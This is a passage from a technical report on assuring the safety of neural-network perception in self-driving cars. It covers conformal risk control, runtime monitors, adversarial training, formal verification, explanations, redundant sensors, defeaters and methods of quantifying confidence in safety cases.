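(n × average share of objects missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted share

Adding 1 counts the next image as a complete failure. With 100 images and a permitted share of 20%, the network may miss at most 19.2% of objects in the calibration images. The method then guarantees that the expected share of misses in a new image is at most 20%, if the new image comes from the same conditions as the others.

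For the limit of one miss in 500, the formula requires 499 images without a miss. The zero-event rule required 1,500 signs because it gives a stronger guarantee, with 95% confidence about one particular network. Conformal risk control limits only the average result over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a team could be unlucky with its 499 images and choose a cut-off that misses too many signs.

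The condition about similar images fails when the weather or light changes. On BDD100K, another public driving dataset, a cut-off calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, above the permitted 20%. Calibrating separately for night-time brought the misses within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make driving nearly impossible. On DAWN, a small dataset of bad-weather images, separate cut-offs worked much better, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

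Taylor and colleagues used a general-purpose detector that they had not retrained for driving, so a specialised one would probably do better. But they also permitted a miss rate of 20%, which is 100 times the invented stop-sign limit of 0.2%. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it depends on the car classifying the weather correctly to choose the right cut-off, and their camera-based weather estimators could not reliably single out fog.

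### Monitors for unfamiliar input and for failure

A monitor is a separate component that checks during driving whether the network's output should be trusted. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Some check whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD, for example by measuring visibility. Out-of-distribution monitors look for input that differs from the training data. Failure monitors look for signs that this network is about to give a wrong answer. Dario and colleagues work on runway detection for aircraft, but the same categories apply to cars.

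Unfamiliar input is only a rough indication of error. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe a sign that is in the training data but that the network has failed to learn, which an out-of-distribution monitor is not designed to flag. They also describe a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings and then moved to one with black ceilings. The monitor may raise an alarm there, even though the ceiling is irrelevant to avoiding obstacles.

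In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured how much this difference matters. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They used several monitors to reject suspicious images and measured the share of people the detector found in the rest. Three out-of-distribution monitors raised this share only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. A monitor trained on examples of the detector's own failures raised it to 84.5%, with false alarms on 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

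This failure monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model trained on a much broader range of images, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much on a scene. The comparison with the other monitors isn't quite even, since they were trained only on images without misses. A monitor trained on the same failures as this one but using only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so the detector's own features contribute most of the gain. On images with rain, snow or fog, the full monitor raised the share from 66.1% to 71.4%, a much smaller improvement.

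The 84.5% leaves out everyone in the rejected images, so it isn't the share of people the car would detect. Zimmermann and colleagues also did not test on driving data or measure how long the monitor takes. Running DINO alongside the detector adds considerable computation. They suggest reducing it by checking only some of the frames, but that would delay the warning.

The team can use the permitted miss rate to work out how good a monitor has to be. If the network misses 1% of stop signs and the limit is 0.2%, the monitor must catch at least 80% of the misses, and the car must respond safely each time. The warning also has to arrive early enough. In the earlier example, a car approaching at 40 mph had about half a second to spare before it needed to brake, so a monitor that takes a second to react would warn too late.

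False alarms also limit how a monitor can be used. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. The earlier emergency-brake example allowed one unintended braking per 500,000 km. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one in 10,000 hours, or one in 360 million frames. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate therefore can't control the brakes directly. The team could require several alarms in a row or use a milder response, such as slowing down gradually, but it then has to show that the remaining warnings still come in time.

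*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) evaluates a monitor on these two quantities, the delay before it detects a problem and the average time between false alarms. The monitor checks predictions of how other road users will move. The car can soon compare those predictions with where the road users actually went, but it can't do this for a pedestrian it never detected.

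### Why a monitor needs its own safety argument

When a manufacturer relies on a monitor, part of its safety claim depends on a second component. If the monitor is also learned, the manufacturer has to answer the same questions about the monitor's training data, test data and thresholds. SMIRK, an emergency-braking system with a published safety case, contains a monitor that needs this scrutiny.

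Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe" and treat a monitor's accuracy as if it were a level of safety. A monitor that is right 99% of the time can still fail during the 1% of driving in which people are at risk. They also found no standard metrics, and very few papers that reported the longest time a monitor might take, which matters more for a braking decision than the average time does.

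The limits that a monitor enforces can be wrong too. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a monitor for a self-parking car. The monitor combines uncertainty about the network and its data with measurements of light, rain, fog and speed to calculate how far the safety case's evidence applies at that moment. This is a promising way to connect a static safety case with current driving conditions.

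They also let a program learn the boundaries of the ODD from simulation runs, but their printed example contains rules that contradict each other. One rule places a car outside the ODD and another places it inside when it is travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather, with visibility of 2 km, lighting of 100 lux and the sun above the lowest angle in the rules. The rules only illustrate the method, but a reviewer of a real monitor would have to find such conflicts before release.

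The safety argument must also cover the car's response to an alarm. Handing control to a driver who is reading, or stopping in a fast lane, may be more dangerous than continuing at a lower speed. An attacker may also be able to mislead both components. Willers and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a network trained to detect attacks can become a target. Zimmermann and colleagues leave attacks on both the detector and DINO to future work.

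### Training against small changes and deliberate attacks

Adversarial training aims to make the network itself less brittle. The team's threat model has to state which changes the network should withstand. Researchers often limit either the largest change to any pixel or the overall size of the change:

overall size = √(sum of squared pixel changes)

Changing 10,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each gives an overall size (L2 norm) of 800. Changing 100 pixels by 80 levels each gives the same overall size, but the largest change is ten times greater. The first could be faint noise across the picture, and the second a small, conspicuous patch. A network can withstand one of these changes and fail on the other.

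Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the permitted changes:

average of [largest loss(f(x + δ), y) over all permitted changes δ]

Checking every change is impossible, so a program searches for a damaging one. It alters each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered image with its correct label. Willers and colleagues note that the search may miss the most damaging change.

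If an attack in a test makes the network miss 10% of signs, at least 10% are vulnerable, and a better attack might make it miss more. Better attacks defeated the published defences that Willers and colleagues list, including one that compressed each image before passing it to the network. A convincing test therefore needs independent attackers who know how the defence works.

Even a perfect result would hold only for the stated changes. Suppose a network withstands every change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. This result does not cover a white sticker on a dark part of a sign, which may change the pixels there by 200 levels. It also does not cover shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which can change the brightness at sharp edges by far more than 8 levels, although a person would see the same scene.

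For a car, the stated changes should include physical ones. Altering individual pixels generally requires access to data inside the vehicle, which Willers and colleagues consider a probably negligible threat, but anyone can put a sticker on a sign. The team should specify the stickers' size and position, print them, and test them at different distances and in different light.

Besides making a network worse on ordinary images, adversarial training can reduce its robustness to other kinds of corruption, as Abrecht and colleagues report. Suppose a standard network misses 0.1% of normal signs and 60% of signs with an adversarial sticker, while a hardened one misses 0.15% and 20%. With q for the share of signs that have a sticker, the two networks miss equally many signs if:

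0.1% × (1 − q) + 60% × q = 0.15% × (1 − q) + 20% × q

q ≈ 0.12%

The hardened network is better overall only if more than about one sign in 800 has such a sticker. But the average is a poor basis for the decision, because an attacker can choose the busiest junction. The manufacturer can instead set separate limits for normal signs and signs under attack. Either way, it has to repeat its earlier tests, because retraining creates a different network.

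### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification aims to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the network's answer. It avoids the main weakness of testing by attack, because a proof covers changes that nobody has tried. Many methods do this by calculating bounds for each step of the network.

Suppose a toy network receives one brightness value x and calculates:

score = max(0, 2x) − max(0, x)

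A positive score means "stop sign". The original image has x = 1, and the permitted change is 0.2, so x lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The first term is then at least 1.6 and the second at most 1.2. The score is therefore at least 0.4, which proves that the answer stays "stop sign".

With a permitted change of 0.4, the first term is at least 1.2 and the second at most 1.4. The calculated lower bound is −0.2, so the proof fails. But the network is safe here too, because the score equals x when x is positive, and so never falls below 0.6. The calculation combined the lowest value of one term with the highest value of the other, which can't occur together. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the network has a weakness.

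A verifier can get a better result by splitting the range. Between 0.6 and 1.0, the score is at least 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, and between 1.0 and 1.4 it is at least 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6, which completes the proof. But in a large network, the number of parts a verifier may have to check can double with each additional unit that switches on or off. Some training methods can make a network easier to verify, but Willers and colleagues found that one of them took considerably longer than ordinary training.

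The more serious difficulty is choosing which property to prove. A network that answers "no stop sign" to every image never changes its answer, so a verifier can easily prove that it is robust. The car needs a network that recognises stop signs, but no one can write "this image shows a stop sign" as a formula over pixels. Verifiers therefore start from labelled images and prove that small changes to them don't alter the network's answer. A proof for 1,500 images covers those images and small changes to them, but it doesn't cover an unusual sign that isn't among them.

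A proven property can also differ from the one that matters on the road. A proof that a network tolerates a uniform loss of contrast doesn't cover real fog, where the loss grows with distance. The team has to show separately that the image changes covered by its proof include those that real weather produces.

Abrecht and colleagues say that people can't formally analyse most properties of deep networks. Hodge and colleagues conclude that the performance of neural networks lacks the theoretical guarantees that certification needs. Their review also covers a method that checks during driving whether the car can safely follow a planned path while other road users move. Engineers can state this property directly because it involves positions, speeds and distances. But the result still depends on perception, because a path that provably avoids every detected object may still lead to a pedestrian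 whom the network missed.

### Explanations as clues

Explanation methods are meant to show why a network produced a particular output. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, one of the grey-box methods that Willers and colleagues mention, produces a heat map of the image. It calculates how strongly each internal feature affects the score for a class such as "stop sign", then highlights the places where the influential features are active. Other methods make the network output an object's attributes along with its class, such as "red" and "octagonal" as well as "stop sign".

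The case for using these methods to find faults is strong. Abrecht and colleagues describe a picture of a monkey that a network classified as a person once somebody had added a guitar, because guitars had become a cue for people. Similarly, a heat map might show that a sign detector relies on the pole. The team could then photograph signs fixed to walls and count how many the network misses. It doesn't have to trust the heat map, because the new test confirms or refutes the suspicion.

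Explanations can also help sort errors. If a network misses 200 signs, a team might find that the heat maps for 80 of them highlight a nearby advertisement. The team could then collect more training images of signs near advertisements. An explanation method that is wrong half the time can still save effort, as long as the team tests its suggestions.

Using explanations as proof is much harder to justify. A heat map that highlights a stop sign shows where the influential features are, but not whether the network used the shape, the colour or a scratch on that particular sign. People may also accept a map because it matches what they expected. Even 300 sensible heat maps could only rule out a rate of bad maps above 1%, assuming the maps were accurate and the images represented real driving.

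A network that is right for the right reasons is plausibly more likely to succeed on new roads. Good test results alone can't show that its reasons are right, since the networks that Safaei and colleagues tested could give the same answer for different reasons. To use an explanation as evidence, the team must first show that it describes the network correctly. The team can blank out the region that a heat map highlights and check whether the network's answer changes more than it does after blanking out other regions of the same size. But blanking also makes the image unnatural, which may itself change the answer.

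No threshold exists for when an explanation is good enough. Hodge and colleagues describe explanation as an active area of research that could supply evidence for safety cases, and add that different people need different explanations. The team doesn't need a threshold when it uses explanations to find faults, because it counts the faults it confirms.

### Two sensors and the errors they share

A car with several sensing channels can detect an object even if one channel misses it. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 1,000, and the car reacts if either detects the object. If the misses are independent, the chance that both fail is:

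0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1 million

Now suppose 1% of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both. Such a shared cause makes both channels miss one object in 100,000. Adding the independent misses gives:

0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

The joint miss rate is now about 1 in 100,000, more than ten times what it would be if the channels missed objects independently. Improving the individual channels on other kinds of object would hardly help, because shared causes account for more than nine in ten joint misses.

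| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that both channels miss an object |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Bad conditions can have a similar effect even without one event that disables both channels. Suppose each channel misses 5% of objects in heavy rain and about 0.05% otherwise, and 1% of objects appear in heavy rain. Each channel still misses about one object in 1,000 overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the joint rate is:

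0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 1 in 40,000

Multiplying the two averages would underestimate the joint rate by a factor of 25, so a team should calculate the rate separately for each condition and then combine the results.

Networks can also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to the sensors. If the same annotators overlooked people lying on the road, both the camera and lidar networks may learn to ignore them. Two different networks connected to one camera provide even less protection, since mud on the lens affects both. Engineers use common cause analysis to find such shared causes of failure in conventional systems, but Willers and colleagues say that neural networks hinder both this and fault tree analysis.

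Sensor alignment is a more familiar example. *FlowCalib* (2026) points out that turning a lidar by 3 degrees misaligns it with a camera just as turning the camera by 3 degrees in the opposite direction does. Comparing the two sensors therefore shows that something has moved, but not which one. If a bent bracket turned both by 3 degrees in the same direction, the comparison would find no problem, and both sensors would place an object 50 metres ahead about 2.6 metres to one side.

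Showing that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 objects without a joint miss. The team could instead collect 300 objects that the camera missed and check whether the lidar found them. If the lidar found all 300, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of the objects the camera misses. At one camera miss per 1,000 objects, collecting those 300 from ordinary driving also takes about 300,000 objects. Searching for difficult cases is faster, but the result then applies to the road only if those cases resemble the camera's ordinary misses.

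The rule for combining the channels matters too. If the car reacts whenever either channel reports an object, it misses fewer objects but reacts to false alarms from both. If it reacts only when both agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses any object that either channel misses. A sticker that misleads a camera may well have no effect on lidar, but that doesn't help if the software requires the camera to confirm what the lidar found.

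### How mature the measures are in 2026

| Measure | Evidence it can provide | Maturity in 2026 | What would count as enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Corrections work well on familiar driving data and less well on corrupted data; no agreed threshold | Small errors near the confidence levels that change the car's behaviour, in every relevant condition |
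| Ensembles and dropout | Disagreement that may indicate doubt | Known for years, but no better than the uncorrected detector in the nuScenes test | High uncertainty on most real errors, including in unfamiliar scenes |
| Conformal risk control | A limit on the average share of missed objects | Early trials on driving data, with many false alarms at night | A limit derived from vehicle risk, a manageable number of false alarms, and reliable recognition of conditions |
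| Out-of-distribution monitor | Warnings of unfamiliar input | Many methods, no standard metrics, weak at predicting errors | Evidence that the warnings catch dangerous errors in time |
| Failure monitor | Share of the network's misses that it catches | Promising on everyday photographs; unproven on the road | The required share of misses caught, few false alarms, a proven maximum delay and a safe response |
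| Adversarial training | Miss rate under stated attacks | Usable, but without general protection and sometimes at a cost to normal performance | Limits met against independent physical attacks and on ordinary images |
| Formal verification | Proof for stated inputs and changes | Narrow for perception; easier to apply to planned paths | A property that follows from the vehicle's requirements, and evidence that the stated changes match real ones |
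| Explanation methods | Suspected causes of errors | Useful for finding faults; unsuitable as proof | For each suspected fault, a separate test that confirms or refutes it |
| Redundant sensing channels | Joint miss rate | Established engineering, but shared errors of networks are hard to measure | A joint rate measured in each condition, with an analysis of common causes |

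## Arguing from partial evidence

Each mitigation supplies only partial evidence. The safety case has to combine this evidence into an argument for release, and its authors have to decide when that argument is complete. People use "complete" in four senses.

### Four meanings of "complete"

| Meaning | What a reviewer can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No claim is left unsupported | Every branch ends in evidence, a stated assumption or an accepted doubt | Whether the lower claims really establish the upper one |
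| No known concern is left out | Every entry on a chosen list has an answer | Whether the list contains everything that matters |
| Argument confidence is high enough | The arithmetic, if there is any | How strongly the evidence supports the claim, and how much confidence the decision needs |
| The case is still current | Software, sensors and ODD match those in the evidence | Whether traffic has changed enough to matter |

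Software can check the first sense. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe a tool that tests whether an argument has a single overall claim, whether all its parts connect, and whether every branch has a proper end. They call an argument that passes these tests valid, and sound only if people also find every reasoning step and piece of evidence convincing.

The early version of the truck argument would have passed the tool's check, even though it lacked the claim that the truck carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. To expose such gaps, Bloomfield and Rushby take a step that splits a claim into parts and attach a side-claim that states why the parts are enough. For the truck, the side-claim would be that a truck that recognises the snow and its own departure from the ODD causes no unreasonable risk, which a reviewer would be unlikely to accept.

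If a step goes through a list of hazards, its side-claim is that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting this with evidence that engineers carefully applied a well-accepted hazard analysis method. That is reasonable for systems whose failures engineers have studied for decades. But the Bosch list of safety concerns gained two new entries between 2020 and 2024, so a team that had dealt with every entry on the 2020 list would still have missed something.

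Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that AI undermines the classical safety case, which relies on a fixed specification and a complete hazard analysis. Developers discover what an AI system can do only after training it, so Lee and colleagues want the safety argument to change as tests reveal new behaviour. They write mainly about generative systems, whose supplier may update the model without notice. A car manufacturer can avoid such updates by freezing the network it tested.

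### Argument patterns and confidence arguments

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at York published a widely used template for such arguments, the *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). It divides the work into six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a diagram in goal structuring notation with blanks for the project's own claims and evidence.

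| AMLAS stage | What the team has to show for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | Which vehicle safety requirements depend on the detector, and where the car will drive |
| Safety requirements | The detector's thresholds follow from those requirements |
| Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Model learning | Training produced a model that meets the thresholds on internal test data |
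| Model verification | The model also meets them on independent data |
| Model deployment | The vehicle requirements still hold once the model runs in the car |

The patterns make it hard to forget a stage, and they let reviewers compare one project with another. But a team can fill in every blank with weak evidence. For example, it can write that the data are complete when some combinations of fog, darkness and glare are missing.

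Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues addressed this weakness in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions* (2019), using pedestrian recognition as their case study. A confidence argument is a separate argument about how far a piece of evidence can be trusted. The main argument might use a low miss rate to show that the detector is good enough. The confidence argument would explain why the measured miss rate is trustworthy, for instance because the labels are accurate and the test images represent the ODD. Separating the two lets readers distinguish claims about the car from claims about the test.

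Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Their example is American bombers in the Second World War. The engines needed armour, even though the aircraft that returned had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). Aircraft hit in the engine tended not to return, so they were missing from the count. A manufacturer's data are biased in the same way if its test cars save only the scenes in which the network detected someone, because the pedestrians it missed are left out.

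Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning*, trace doubt about such arguments to the complexity of both the task and the model. They look for weaknesses in the context the argument assumes, the evidence, and the inference from evidence to claim. For example, the ODD description might omit unlit streets, the labels might be unreliable, or a conclusion about night driving might rest on tests at dusk. They conclude that qualitative arguments must accompany measurements, and that the manufacturer has to keep refining the case after release.

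### How to use a defeater

Eliminative argumentation turns each suspected weakness into a specific objection that the team must answer. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed it from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that one can establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. On this view, another thousand successful tests add little confidence if they leave the same objection unanswered.

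*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim might be false. An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater shows that the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is accurate.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as "two out of three". This doesn't mean that the claim has a 67% chance of being true, because the third defeater may be the one that matters, and there may be others that nobody has identified.

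Bloomfield, of City St George's in London, and Rushby, of the research institute SRI in California, built defeaters into a stricter method that they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They had seen conventional safety cases struggle with autonomous systems based on machine learning. Their method handles an objection as follows:

1. A reviewer attaches a doubt to a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. From then on, the tool treats the affected claim as unsupported.
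2. The team investigates. It either dismisses the doubt as unwarranted or sharpens it into a specific defeater.
3. If the evidence bears the defeater out, the team has to change the argument, and possibly the car.
4. If the evidence refutes the defeater, the claim recovers its support. The defeater stays on record, so that later reviewers with the same question can find the answer.
5. If the team can't eliminate the defeater but shows that the risk is small enough, it may accept it as a residual doubt.

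A confirmed defeater usually makes a claim unsupported without making it false. If the labels in a night test turn out to be bad, the detector may still work well at night, but the test is no longer evidence that it does.

The team may stop when the argument is indefeasible, meaning that the team has considered every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this standard from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, because actually knowing that a system is safe would require omniscience.

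The standard is demanding, but a team can answer only the objections that someone thinks of, and people can disagree about what counts as "credible". Neural networks make this worse. Bloomfield and Rushby, who wrote their 2024 paper mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, hold that justified confidence needs a "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. Nobody has that for a deep network, so the defeaters are most useful for checking whether its test results mean what the team thinks they mean.

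### One claim about night driving

Suppose a team claims that its camera network finds pedestrians at night. To make this claim testable, the team specifies that on city streets the network detects a pedestrian in time to stop in at least 499 of 500 encounters, whatever the person's clothing or posture. The evidence is 1,500 separate night encounters without a late detection. Reviewers raise three defeaters.

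The first defeater is that annotators may have overlooked people in dark clothes. This undermines the evidence, because a test can't count a miss if the person has no label. The team searches recordings from the test cars' thermal cameras and finds 40 pedestrians without labels. The network had detected all 40 in time. A reviewer objects that a thermal camera may miss people on warm nights, when the road is about as warm as they are. The team checks the dates and finds that all the drives were on cold nights. It records this condition and closes the defeater.

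The second defeater is that all 1,500 encounters took place under working street lamps. The claim also covers dark streets, so it could be false even if every label is correct, which makes this an undercutting defeater. The team records 300 encounters on unlit streets, and the network detects the pedestrian too late in nine of them. That rate of 3% is 15 times the limit. The team removes unlit streets from the ODD and narrows the claim. It must now also claim that the car recognises an unlit street early enough to respond safely, and reviewers can attach defeaters to that claim too.

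The third defeater is that the network may miss a person lying on the road, which would rebut the claim directly. None of the 1,500 pedestrians was lying down. The team can't ask people to lie in front of test cars, so it places 30 dummies on a lit test track, and the network finds them all in time. The defeater stays open because, by the zero-event rule, 30 trials without a miss exclude only miss rates above about 10%, and a dummy may look different from a real person.

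Bloomfield and Rushby let a team accept an open defeater only if the likelihood of being wrong about it, combined with the worst possible consequence, stays below a threshold. Suppose the fleet encounters a person lying on the road five times a year. At a miss rate of 10%, it would fail to detect someone in time once every two years, probably with fatal results. If the manufacturer allows any single doubt to account for at most one death in ten years, the risk from this one is five times the limit.

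The cars also have a lidar, which found all 30 dummies as well. If the two channels fail independently, at most 1% of people lying on the road would be missed by both. That would be about one person in 20 years, so the team can accept the remaining doubt. It has to record that this decision assumes independent failures, because a common cause could bring the rate back up to 10%.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort such risks into four levels:

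| Level | Meaning | May it remain at release? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone exceeds the threshold | No |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many could exceed it together | Only if the total is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose total stays below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold | Yes |

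The lidar turns a significant doubt into a minor one. Ten doubts of the same size would together allow one death every two years, so the team has to keep a running total. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say where the threshold should be. The manufacturer has to derive it from its acceptance criterion, and the limit of one death in ten years can be challenged like any other figure in the case.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, listing the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that decision and the possible impact. The record matters most for dismissed defeaters. Without it, a reader of the night-driving case a year later would not know that the thermal check depended on cold weather. The paper also warns of defeaters that merely inflate confidence. A team could raise twenty easy objections, refute them all and appear to have tested its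 argument rigorously.

### Three ways to put a number on confidence

Confidence in an argument is a degree of belief, so many researchers express it as a probability. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives historical examples for and against doing this. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

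A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing how they depend on each other. Each statement has a table of probabilities, and Bayes' theorem updates the probabilities of the statements when new evidence arrives. Suppose the team initially gives the night detector an 80% chance of being good enough, and there is a 10% chance that the annotators overlooked people in dark clothes. A good detector passes the test 95% of the time. A bad one passes 5% of the time if the labels are right, and 70% of the time if the annotators overlooked those people.

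P(pass if bad) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 11.5%

P(good after a pass) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.115) ≈ 97%

Now suppose the detector passes a second test with labels from the same annotators. If the team treated the two tests as independent, its confidence would rise to 99.6%. But if the annotators overlooked dark clothes in the first test, they also did so in the second. Taking this into account gives a confidence of 98.6%, which leaves almost four times as much doubt.

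The example also shows why a different kind of evidence is worth more than a repeat of the same test. A good detector is about eight times as likely as a bad one to pass the first test. Among detectors that pass, a good one is only about twice as likely as a bad one to pass the second, because a bad detector that passed once probably benefited from bad labels and will benefit again. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given everything already known. A check with the thermal camera fits that description much better than another batch of images from the same annotators.

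The probabilities are the weak part of a Bayesian network. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities in their own example, about software testing, were "plucked from the air", and they value the exercise mainly for exploring relationships. Their example also contains a mistake that a reviewer could catch. Their table gives incorrect software a 5% chance of passing the test if the test standard is correct and a 30% chance if it is bad, so the overall probability cannot exceed 30%, but they report 33%.

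Dempster-Shafer theory treats ignorance separately from disbelief. An assessor divides belief in a claim among "true", "false" and "don't know". If, after a night test, the assessor assigns 70% to "true", 10% to "false" and 20% to "don't know", then belief in the claim is 70% and its plausibility, the share not assigned to "false", is 90%. This split distinguishes strong evidence on both sides from no evidence at all, whereas a single probability of 50% can mean either.

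To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their shares, discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. If an expert review gives 60%, 10% and 30%, the contradictory combinations add up to 13%:

belief = (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 86%

The plausibility rises to 93%. The rule can go badly wrong when the sources disagree. Suppose one analyst is 99% sure that dark clothing caused a miss and gives glare 1%, while another is 99% sure that motion blur caused it and also gives glare 1%. Glare is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled.

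Conservative Bayesian inference combines confidence from an argument with a record of operation. Suppose the argument justifies 95% confidence that a system has no dangerous fault. The other 5% covers a fault that causes failures at an unknown rate λ. After a distance T without failure, the chance of another 10T without failure is:

(0.95 + 0.05·e^(−11λT)) / (0.95 + 0.05·e^(−λT))

Whatever the failure rate λ is, the result never falls below about 96%, because a high rate would probably have caused a failure already and a low one will probably not cause one soon. The method is called conservative because it assumes the worst value of λ. Without any prior confidence, operating for a period T without failure gives only about an even chance of operating for another T without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to explain how regulators can accept aircraft software that must fail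 less than once in a billion hours. Testing alone would take about a billion hours, but good prior confidence and a gradual introduction into service might reduce this to about 10,000.

A car manufacturer would like to shorten its road tests this way, but the assumption doesn't fit a perception network well. Every such network sometimes misses a pedestrian, so nobody can be 95% confident that it never will. The team could instead claim 95% confidence that dangerous misses are too rare to matter over the distance in question. That confidence level has to come from the safety argument, and the result depends largely on it. If it is 50% instead of 95%, the guaranteed chance falls to about 60%.

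### Fourteen concerns at 95% each

Suppose a manufacturer works through the fourteen Bosch concerns and is 95% confident that it has dealt with each one. Its confidence that it has dealt with all of them could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on how much the remaining doubts overlap. Imagine 100 equally plausible versions of the truth, with each concern still a problem in five of them. If it is the same five for every concern, the manufacturer has dealt with everything in the other 95. If no two concerns are problems in the same version, 14 × 5 = 70 versions contain a problem and only 30 do not.

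| Assumption | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The doubts never overlap (sum of doubts) | 1 − 14 × 0.05 | 30% |
| The doubts are independent (product) | 0.95¹⁴ | 49% |
| The doubts overlap completely (weakest link) | Lowest of the fourteen | 95% |
| Each concern covers a separate, equal share of the risk (average) | 14 × 0.95 / 14 | 95% |
| Each answer alone would prove the whole claim (product of doubts) | 1 − 0.05¹⁴ | Almost 100% |

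The true figure is at least 30% however the doubts are related, and it can't exceed 95%. The 49% assumes the doubts are independent, so it isn't a safe compromise. Some doubts clearly share causes, since poor coverage of the ODD makes both data bias and unknown behaviour in rare cases more likely. That would raise the figure above 49%, but nobody knows by how much.

The last two rows measure different things. An average estimates the share of the risk the team has dealt with, but high confidence about thirteen concerns can hide a serious problem with the fourteenth. The product of doubts suits two independent arguments for the same conclusion. A team could use it for two independent studies that each show the labels are accurate, but not for fourteen separate problems, because accurate labels don't protect the network against an adversarial sticker.

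To be 95% confident about all fourteen by either of the first two methods, the manufacturer needs about 99.6% confidence in each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same difficulty in a short argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, where each of seven components needed 99.3% for an overall 95%. They doubt that anyone can justify such figures, especially for judgements about the future.

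Small differences between these high figures have a large effect on their product, which is 87% if each of the fourteen concerns is at 99% and about 95% if each is at 99.6%. A reviewer probably could not reliably tell 99% confidence from 99.6%. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such estimates more reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts. This makes an estimate easier to repeat and inspect, but the panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

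### Graydon and Holloway's test

In a 2016 study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, and most of the others used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to the inventors' own examples and found that all twelve techniques could produce implausible results.

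In one example, a system counted as safe if engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. With 99.9% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.996% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.404%. A manufacturer using this method could therefore report high confidence in safety with almost no confidence that its list of safety concerns was complete.

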